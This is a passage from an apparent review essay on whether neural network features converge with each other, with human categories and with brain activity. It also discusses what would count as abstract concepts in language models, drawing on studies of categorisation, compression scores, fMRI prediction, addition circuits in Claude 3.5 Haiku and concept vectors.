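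There is also no clear measurement of feature overlap across models that differ only in size. The Pythia models nearly meet this condition because they were trained on the same data in the same order, but the data are mainly English. BLOOM is multilingual and comes in several sizes, but Gidi and colleagues compared its attention heads, not its features.

A convincing test would involve training models of several sizes on the same multilingual text and comparing them both after equal training and at equal performance. Each model would need several autoencoders, because autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different latents. The test would also have to include interventions on the features, since two languages can activate the same feature even if the model uses it in only one of them.

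## Comparison with human categories and brains

Two networks can share a feature that matches no human concept, and comparing the networks with each other would not reveal the mismatch. Researchers have therefore compared models with people, using psychological experiments on categories and recordings of brain activity. People are only a partly independent reference point for language models, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

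Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with classic data on human categories. They concluded that language models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning. The claim about compression is the weakest part of the study because of how they measured compression.

### Do models form the same categories?

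The human data came from experiments published by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. Most of the models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. Shani and colleagues also included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers.

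They represented each item with a static embedding and a contextual embedding. A static embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for a word before it processes any context. A contextual embedding consists of the activations in a later layer when the model reads a sentence such as "This is a chair." They then grouped the items with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories.

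Agreement between the clusters and the human categories was measured with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score was typically about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads text in both directions, whereas most current language models are decoders, which read from left to right. Encoders also did better in a small comparison of models with matched training data.

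Larger models did not agree more with the human categories in English, but they did when the items were translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, perhaps because small models learn too little from the limited text in those languages. In OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly.

The results for static embeddings are less certain. The study gives their average agreement as about 0.45, but no score in its detailed table is above 0.29, and many are close to 0. The table also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative. These problems do not directly affect the scores for the best layers.

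### Typical and untypical members

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether models represent such differences, Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, and correlated the results with human ratings. (The captions of their result tables instead describe similarity to the centre of a cluster.) The correlations for the three sets of human data were:

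| Model | Static embeddings | Layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.15, 0.16, 0.16 | −0.11, 0.02, 0.05 |
| BERT-large | 0.38, 0.28, 0.25 | −0.12, 0.15, 0.03 |
| Text encoder of CLIP | 0.53, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.13, 0.06, 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44, 0.35, 0.44 | No separate layers |

Most models scored below 0.2. This is not very surprising for static embeddings. Llama splits the average item into about 2.2 tokens, so an item's static embedding is often an average of word fragments that the model has not yet combined.

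Correlations were usually even weaker in the contextual results, which partly answers this objection. But Shani and colleagues chose the layer that best separated the categories, which may not be the layer that best represents typicality. A model could also encode typicality in many ways other than similarity to a category name.

Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how typical items were of eight categories, then compared its ratings with lists of examples that people had produced for each category. The average correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but only 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese lists came from children, which may explain the low correlation.

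These ratings show that the model has information about typicality, but they don't show that typical members lie close to the category's name in its activation space. The model might also have read similar lists in training. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, found that models were better at picking the more typical of two items when the items differed more in typicality for people. Models may therefore capture clear differences in typicality but miss finer ones.

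### Representing a concept from its description

A better choice of activations can also reveal more structure inside a model. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions instead of single words. For example, the model might read "Earth's natural satellite" and have to answer "moon". After seeing 24 examples of descriptions paired with the right words, it answered correctly 89 percent of the time.

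The researchers took the activations from which the model predicted each word and assigned every concept to the category whose average activations were nearest. This matched the human category 91 percent of the time. They also used the activations to rank members of a category by a property, such as animals by speed. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82.

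This shows that a language model can represent fine differences within a category, which Shani and colleagues suggest models mostly miss. It does not directly contradict the weak typicality results, because speed and typicality are different properties. Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use these fine-grained representations when they generate ordinary text.

The model still differed from people in another test, in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Its representations predicted their choice 52 percent of the time. Chance would give 33 percent, and the estimated maximum was 68 percent because people do not always agree. The model did worst when people relied on colour or texture, which text may describe poorly.

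People and models may also differ in what they consider similar. In a few examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while models matched "cat" with "rat" and "dryer" with "dishwasher". People chose by association, and the models chose things of the same type. This does not fit Shani and colleagues' suggestion that models rely on flat statistical associations, though there are too few examples for a firm conclusion.

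### A score for compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues' conclusion about compression depends on a score for how well a grouping C organises a set of items X:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. If all items are equally likely, it equals log₂ of the number of items minus the average, over items, of log₂ of the item's group size. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group in the model's embedding space. The weight β sets how much D affects the score, and it was 1 in the main comparison. A lower score counts as a better balance between compression and meaning.

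Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 5 and the seal at 6. The two flying animals are close together, and so are the two swimming ones.

| Grouping | Bits | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (robin, penguin) and mammals (bat, seal) | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Flyers (robin, bat) and swimmers (penguin, seal) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
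| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

It takes two bits to identify one of four animals. If we know which pair an animal belongs to, we need only one more bit, so knowing the pair provides one bit of information. The centre of the birds is at 2.5, and each bird is 2.5 away from it, a squared distance of 6.25. The mammals are the same distance from their centre at 3.5.

When Shani and colleagues applied the score to real models, the k-means clusters always scored lower than the human categories. A second measure, cluster entropy, was also higher for the human categories. They take these results as evidence that models favour statistical efficiency, while human concepts preserve the richness needed for flexible reasoning.

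### Why the models' clusters almost had to win

In the example, grouping by biology and grouping by movement compress the animals equally. Their scores differ only because the model puts animals that move alike close together. If another model placed the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 5 and the seal at 6, the two scores would be reversed, even though the human categories had not changed. A high score for human categories therefore shows that they fit a model's layout poorly. The score does not measure how similar things seem to people, so it cannot show that the categories are inefficient for them.

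The method also favours the models' clusters, because k-means is designed to reduce the same spread that the score penalises. If k-means started from the human categories, no step would increase the spread, so it would end with a grouping at least as tight as the human one. Even if the embeddings were random numbers, k-means clusters would probably score better than human categories.

Scores are also hard to compare between models, because the spread depends on the scale of the embeddings but the number of bits does not. Doubling all the distances in the example raises the score for birds and mammals from 7.25 to 26, but the score for flyers and swimmers only from 1.25 to 2. Unless researchers first put all the embeddings on a common scale, a model could score worse just because its embeddings have larger values.

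Among 13 models, the score's correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that efficient compression does not predict ability. Another explanation is that the score does not measure a kind of compression that matters for the task.

### Compression for a purpose

Whether compression discards anything valuable depends on what the representation is for. An MP3 file loses little for listeners because it leaves out sounds they can hardly hear. The information bottleneck framework formalises this idea by measuring how much information a representation keeps about a separate target. Shani and colleagues had no such target, so they adapted the framework to use the spread within groups instead.

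In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used the text that comes next as the target. They divided the information a model's representations carry about this target by the information they carry about the preceding text. A model that kept only information that helps it predict the target would score 1.

In OLMo 2 7B, the representations first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the preceding text that did not help with prediction. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little late in training. Across six model families, models with better compression scored higher on six benchmarks. This correlation does not show that compression made the models better, but it does suggest that Shani and colleagues may have found no link with MMLU because of the score they used.

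Human categories also look efficient when measured against a suitable target. Having more colour words lets speakers describe colours more precisely, but the words also carry more information. The amount of information they carry limits how accurately a listener can work out which colour the speaker meant. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) found that colour naming across languages comes close to this limit.

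Their method measures accuracy in a colour space based on human perception. This favours human categories, much as using a model's own embeddings favours its clusters. The advantage is smaller for colour words, because nobody constructed them by minimising the score, so they could have turned out inefficient. The result is good evidence against the general claim that human categories sacrifice efficiency, although colours may differ from categories such as furniture.

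### Can language models develop efficient categories?

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) applied the same test to language models in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. They first asked 39 models to name 330 colours, presented as numbers or images. Many matched English speakers poorly, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest.

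A model could do well on this test by repeating what its training text contained about English colour words. In a second experiment, four models therefore learned made-up words that the researchers had assigned to colours at random. Each model received some examples and labelled all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The prompts gave the colours as lists of numbers, without identifying them as colours.

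The categories became more efficient and more like those of human languages, and were close to the limit after about four rounds. Only Gemini developed systems as varied in complexity as human ones. The other three models ended up with simpler systems, which fits the idea that models compress too much, though Gemini's results show that not all language models do. The other three may have been worse at learning from long lists of examples, since some prompts contained 84.

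These experiments measure which names the models choose, not their internal features.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

Researchers also compare models with people by using a model's activations to predict brain activity. They record brain activity in people listening to a story and run the same story through a model. For each location in the brain, they then fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict the recorded activity, and test it on new stories. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 22 of them used this prediction method.

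The middle layers of language models usually predict brain activity best. In February 2026, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tried to explain why in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They compared the layers of six language models and three speech models with fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and with recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people during a 30-minute podcast.

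In the language models, the layers that best matched the brain were 40 to 70 percent of the way through the network. One existing explanation for the match is that brains and language models both learn by predicting what comes next. But if this explained the differences between layers, the last layer would match best, because it is the best at predicting the next word.

Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension was a better guide. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways activations vary, even if they lie on a curved surface. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes two dimensions to draw. Across all layers and models, a layer's intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with how well the layer predicted the fMRI recordings and 0.43 with how well it predicted the electrode recordings. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension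 was usually the best predictor or adjacent to the best.

In language models, probes could also read meaning and grammar most easily near these layers, while surface properties of the text were easier to read in earlier layers. As Pythia-6.9B trained, its intrinsic dimension and its ability to predict brain activity rose together.

High dimension alone did not produce a strong correlation with fMRI activity. Cheng and colleagues also built random features with no knowledge of language. As they increased the dimension of these features, the correlation levelled off at about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the models' best layers, even where those layers had lower intrinsic dimension. They conclude that the stronger correlation comes from the rich, abstract information in the middle layers, and that high dimension is a by-product of this information.

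An intervention supports this explanation. When researchers trained a speech model to predict brain activity better, its intrinsic dimension rose and it represented more information about meaning. But they did this with only one model and did not identify which features improved the predictions. "Abstract" here covers many kinds of grammatical and semantic information, not only general concepts.

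Evidence is mixed on whether language models match the brain better as they become larger or more capable. López-Cardona and colleagues describe several studies in which the match improved with size. In another study, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed after the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions, which matters because a larger model has more activations to combine when predicting brain activity. A further study found that models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

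### Gaps between vision models and the visual cortex

The visual cortex should be a good test of convergence for vision models, because both process the same kind of input. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault discusses the main differences between them in a November 2026 essay, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026). He treats convergence as the default and the differences as a way to learn what is special about the brain.

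The most obvious gap is that artificial networks explain only about half the variance in the activity of neurons in the high-level visual cortex, a figure that has barely changed in ten years. Mineault cites a study in which vision models with more than about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted these neurons less well. In another study, models kept behaving more like people as they were trained on more data, but their match with the brain stopped improving. Both results count against the idea that better vision models will simply converge on the brain.

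Mineault also describes a geometric mismatch between models and brains. Researchers usually predict brain activity from a model's activations, but Muzellec and Kar did the reverse and found it harder. This can happen if the model has features that the brain region lacks. Suppose the region encodes one feature, while the model encodes that feature and two unrelated ones of equal strength. The model's activations can predict the region's activity perfectly, but the region's activity can explain only a third of the variance in the model's activations.

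Some of the model's additional features may be unreliable patterns that do not help it generalise. Networks trained to resist slightly altered images were easier to predict from brain activity, which supports this. Mineault argues that models and brains can still share a small core of strong dimensions, because methods that weight strong dimensions more heavily would barely register the many weak ones. The comparison of 162 vision models likewise found some shared dimensions and many specific to one model.

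### Why prediction does not show shared concepts

A weighted sum of a model's features can predict brain activity without including the feature that the brain uses. Suppose a brain region responds to bright scenes, and a model has a feature for beaches. If most beaches in the experiment's photographs are bright, the beach feature will help predict the region's activity. Testing on new photographs would not reveal this mismatch if their beaches were bright too.

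The random features contained no learned concepts but still predicted some brain activity, so a positive correlation may mean little. Cheng and colleagues compared a model against random features and showed that learning improves the prediction, but the improvement could come from any information that varies with the story, such as its topic, grammar or emotional tone.

Xu and colleagues used Llama's representations of object descriptions to predict how the brain responds to pictures of those objects. The predictions worked in high-level visual areas and also in early ones, which process simple properties such as edges, even though Llama had no visual input. This is probably because objects of the same kind tend to look alike, so information about what an object is also helps predict the brain's response to its appearance.

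To test for a shared concept, researchers would need to separate it from what usually accompanies it, for example by showing beaches at night and bright places that aren't beaches. If the same model feature still predicted the brain region's activity, the two would be more likely to represent the same thing. Even then, the brain and the model might use the information differently. Researchers can change a feature in a model and observe how the model's answers change, but they can seldom make an equally precise change in a human brain.

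## Whether general features are abstract concepts

A feature can be active in many languages and match a human category without doing everything philosophers and psychologists expect of a concept. Interpretability researchers often use a weaker standard. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Even a feature that detects commas would probably meet this definition.

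### What a concept has to do

Someone who has the concept of a dog can apply it to a breed they have never seen and combine it with other concepts, as in "a dog on a surfboard". They can also misapply it to a fox in poor light, and infer from it that the animal probably barks. Each of these abilities suggests a test on a network:

| What a concept does | How to test a feature for it |
|---|---|
| Applies to new instances | Present the concept in unfamiliar wording and formats, and check that the feature is active |
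| Combines with other concepts | Use combinations that were missing from the training data, and check the output |
| Can misrepresent | Find cases where the feature is active by mistake, and check whether the model goes wrong in the way the mistake predicts |
| Supports inference | Change the feature, and check whether conclusions that depend on it change too |

Lindsey and colleagues tested inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the researchers had not named it in the prompt. When they suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the other likely diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. We would expect this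 if the features supported an inference, but it is only one case.

Combination is harder to test, partly because philosophers disagree about how much of it conceptual thought requires. Gareth Evans's generality constraint says that someone who can think that John is happy and that Mary is tired must also be able to think that John is tired. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) says this requires complete and unrestricted combination, and notes that other philosophers, such as Peter Carruthers, consider partial combination enough.

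In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar requirement, systematicity, to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) recounts their example that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of systematicity. A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences only if each word appeared in every permitted position in its training data, while a strongly systematic one can also handle words in positions where they never appeared. For example, a strongly systematic network could handle "Peter knows that John loves Mary" even if "Mary" had appeared only as a subject in training.

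Results on networks are mixed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as systematic, and found failures on Lake and Baroni's own grammar and on slightly altered versions of it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that large language models learned logical concepts, combined them, and revised their guesses as evidence came in. The models matched human learning better than symbolic programs with built-in logic did. The two findings are compatible because they concern very different networks and tasks.

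People may not meet the strictest standard either. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) objects that human language is only partly systematic, so a network that combines words imperfectly may still capture much of it. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) suggests that it is more useful to ask whether a model uses the rules and parts that underlie the data than whether it is systematic. Researchers usually have to look inside the model to find out.

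### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku works on along two paths at once. One path estimates the answer. In this path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

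The feature for 6 + 9 behaves like a small lookup table, and it is active in varied texts. In a table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the next one began at minute 6. The feature was active where Haiku had to predict that this next observation would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which here gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

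The citation does not contain the number 1959, so the feature cannot simply be responding to a printed 9. The feature also combines with others, such as those for the journal's founding date. Similar features can perform a step in a longer calculation. When Haiku computes (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to answer 9, but in this context their result is also used in the multiplication.

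The feature is therefore general, and Haiku uses it, but it covers only one of the 55 entries in the addition table, counting a + b and b + a as the same entry. A model could have a perfect feature for each entry and still not represent what the entries have in common.

Changing the number base would help show whether a model has learned the rule for addition or memorized a table of sums. In base 9, the sum 6 + 8 is written as 15 instead of 14. Someone who understands addition can work this out, but a memorized base-10 entry for 6 + 8 gives a last digit of 4, which is wrong in base 9. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models did badly at base-9 arithmetic, though newer models may do better.

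People memorise the one-digit table too, so relying on it does not count against Haiku. But people also learn to carry the one, which lets them use the table to add numbers of any length. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Yet for this prompt they found the same estimating and lookup features as before.

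Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. Haiku can therefore state the rule without applying it. By contrast, a small network that uses the Clock algorithm applies one formula to every pair of numbers but cannot describe it.

### The same picture from two different networks

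Kumar and colleagues treat Haiku's method as one sign of a wider problem. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to organise their knowledge badly in two ways. The networks split a single concept into disconnected pieces used in different contexts (fracture), and they mix abilities that should be independent (entanglement). For example, an image generator might be unable to change a person's hair colour without also changing the trees behind them.

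To show that this can happen even when the output is perfect, Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image that shows everything the network can do, because it has no other inputs. Each neuron's activations also form an image, so we can see what each neuron contributes.

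One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by selection. Each visitor saw 15 images and chose which to develop further. An algorithm then altered the networks that drew the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons, to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights, and trained it by the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It learned to draw nearly the same skull.

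In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed irregular patches through 12 layers and produced a symmetrical pattern only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might make the skull wink or widen its mouth, while such changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

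A rotation could hide a tidy structure, as it hid the fur feature in the earlier example, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at principal components and changed the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network's skull still lost its shape, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. The results were similar for two other Picbreeder images.

Even perfect output therefore cannot show that a network has a single, reusable concept. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about language models, because its network was trained on only one skull. Learning that skulls are symmetrical would not have reduced that network's error, whereas a language model is trained on many examples that share the same regularities. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and leave this for future work.

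They also looked for signs of fracture in the behaviour of large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The kind of object clearly affected the answer, but so few trials cannot show that GPT-3 had separate methods for adding stationery and animals. GPT-4 got such sums right, but by the logic of the skull experiment, this does not show that it has only one method.

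Other experiments suggest that ordinary training can produce cleaner representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences that several hidden processes had produced together. The transformers represented each process separately, even when they had enough dimensions to represent every combination of the processes' states. With five processes of three states each, for example, they would track 15 states instead of 243. Real text may not divide so neatly into independent parts.

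Researchers can also encourage tidier representations directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress a network's activations, and rewarded the network for making them easy to compress. In networks that drew a Picbreeder butterfly, the neurons' patterns became more regular. At the best setting, the median run of a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Fracture is therefore not inevitable in this kind of training, but Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models.

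### Whether a relation survives a change of format

Haiku's features for opposites worked in English, French and Chinese, but the question had the same form in each language. A more demanding test also changes the form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define an abstract representation of a concept as one that stays the same under every change that preserves the concept:

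f(t(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a prompt that expresses the concept, t is a change such as translating the prompt or turning it into a multiple-choice question, and f is the model's representation.

They first tested function vectors, which earlier researchers had proposed as compact representations of tasks. If a prompt contains the pairs hot → cold and big → small, a language model will usually continue with opposites. As in the study of verb endings, researchers find the attention heads responsible by copying each head's output into the model's run on another prompt, here one with scrambled pairs. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the most effective heads. Adding the vector for opposites to the model's activations on the prompt "fast:" can make it answer "slow".

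In Llama 3.1, function vectors for opposites were similar in English and French, but the vectors for opposites from multiple-choice questions were quite different. Those were similar to the vectors from multiple-choice questions about categories, such as table → furniture. Function vectors therefore represent the format of a question as well as the relation between the words.

Opiełka and colleagues then used a different standard, selecting heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of the best three heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

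The method found no such vector for "previous" and "next". No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, while the best head for relations between words scored 0.75. The larger Llama model could still name the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, 98 percent of the time. But it did badly on puzzles that require the idea of "next" in an unfamiliar order, where "abc" might become "abd" and the model has to change another string in the same way. Accuracy was 35 percent with the normal alphabet, 10 percent after the researchers moved two letters, and zero after they moved ten. This suggests that the model relied on memorised lists. It could also have a representation of "next" that is not a direction, which the method would miss.

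Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the comparison to seven relations and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The two kinds of vector came from almost entirely different heads. In every model, the ten best heads for one kind and the ten best for the other had at most one head in common.

To see what the vectors do, they wrote prompts that mixed pairs of opposites with French translations. In one example the prompt ended with "salty", and Llama was most likely to translate it, giving "sweet" a probability of only 2 percent. The researchers then added a vector for opposites that they had taken from other prompts. The table shows which token gained the most probability:

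| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French questions | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The concept vector comes much closer than the function vector to representing oppositeness in general, but it seems to contribute less to producing the answer. In the 2025 experiments, when the prompt gave no examples of opposites, adding a function vector to the larger Llama model produced the right answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a concept vector. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, but they cannot start the task on their own.

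Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The heads behind concept vectors may detect a relation, while those behind function vectors apply it in the required format. Alternatively, concept vectors may belong to a backup circuit that the model rarely needs. In that case, the model would have an abstract representation of "opposite" but would usually answer without using it. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

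### Following the rules of an invented language

Models can also transfer what they have learned to forms that hardly occur in their training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models rely only on superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They gave GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which reasoned in writing before answering, the rules of invented languages but no example outputs. They collected 50 responses from each model for each set of rules.

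One experiment tested whether models use unusual letter pairs merely because the pairs appear in the prompt. One prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, while another described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The unusual pairs made up 0.2 percent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57 percent in its typical new-language story. Repeating the prompt cannot alone explain this difference. Llama, which had no further training as an assistant, did not reliably distinguish the two instructions.

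In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after every main verb. When also told to make the two verbs unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs, even though neighbouring verbs in English tend to be related.

The hardest tasks required translating between two invented languages. For example, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying the ending would change the meaning. All five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but a model could achieve this by copying useful fragments of the prompt. Qwen's occasional perfect translations are much better evidence that it followed the rules.

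Performance fell sharply when the answer could not contain any character from the prompt. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the version of Qwen that reasoned in writing had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. So even the models that followed unfamiliar rules depended heavily on familiar symbols.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models can form abstractions based on meaning, but they do not claim that the models understand language as people do. Their results are hard to explain by familiar word patterns alone. But they studied only outputs, so they cannot say whether a model used one general feature for the past tense or several narrow ones. Written reasoning makes this harder to judge, because a model can apply the rules one at a time in writing without combining them in a single internal representation.

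### What a feature is about

Even a feature that passes all these tests might not represent anything, depending on what representation requires. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that current evidence supports a graded kind of understanding. They regard understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing through one feature.
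- State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the rule behind them.

A model can reach different levels of understanding in different tasks, and can use memorised fragments and shortcuts alongside more sophisticated methods. On this view, Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 could count as conceptual understanding because it connects a sum, a table and a citation, but it falls short of a principled understanding of addition.

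Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the bridge in several languages and in images. A feature for famous landmarks could do the same, so Beckmann and Queloz add that the feature's strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present. The feature also affects the model's behavior, since Claude described its own physical form as the bridge when researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum.

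This answer also bears on misrepresentation, because Claude was applying the concept to something that is not a bridge. That counts as an error only if the feature's function is to represent the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training can give the feature this function, because training preserves internal states that have useful effects, much as evolution preserves useful organs.

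Landau and Keren argue that a state must do more than correlate with something to represent it. Besides Fodor's puzzle about horses seen in bad light, they raise the problem that correlation doesn't single out one cause in a chain. A dog causes a pattern of light, which causes an image on the retina, which causes activity in the brain. That activity correlates with every earlier step, so correlation cannot explain why it represents the dog and not the light.

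One influential solution is that a state represents whatever it evolved to indicate. The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on this view its thoughts would not be about anything. A language model has no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer, which is that a system's states can acquire content through learning and feedback, as long as those states reliably help the system succeed.

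Both papers therefore accept that correlation is not enough and that training could give a feature content. They disagree mainly about how much researchers have already shown. Landau and Keren ask for evidence of how a feature contributes to success and failure in a task. The Golden Gate answer provides little such evidence because the researchers caused the error by forcing the feature to an extreme value.

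Lindsey and colleagues found a more natural error in Haiku. When someone asks Haiku a question, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

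These features may have misrepresented Haiku as having the answer, or they may have correctly represented the name as familiar, in which case the mistake came later. Their effect favours the first explanation, because they suppress Haiku's refusal to answer, which is useful only if it has an answer to give. But a model has usually learned something about people whose names are familiar, so training could also have led a feature for mere familiarity to suppress refusal. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need many cases in which the name is familiar but the model lacks the answer, and others in which the name is unfamiliar but the model has the answer.
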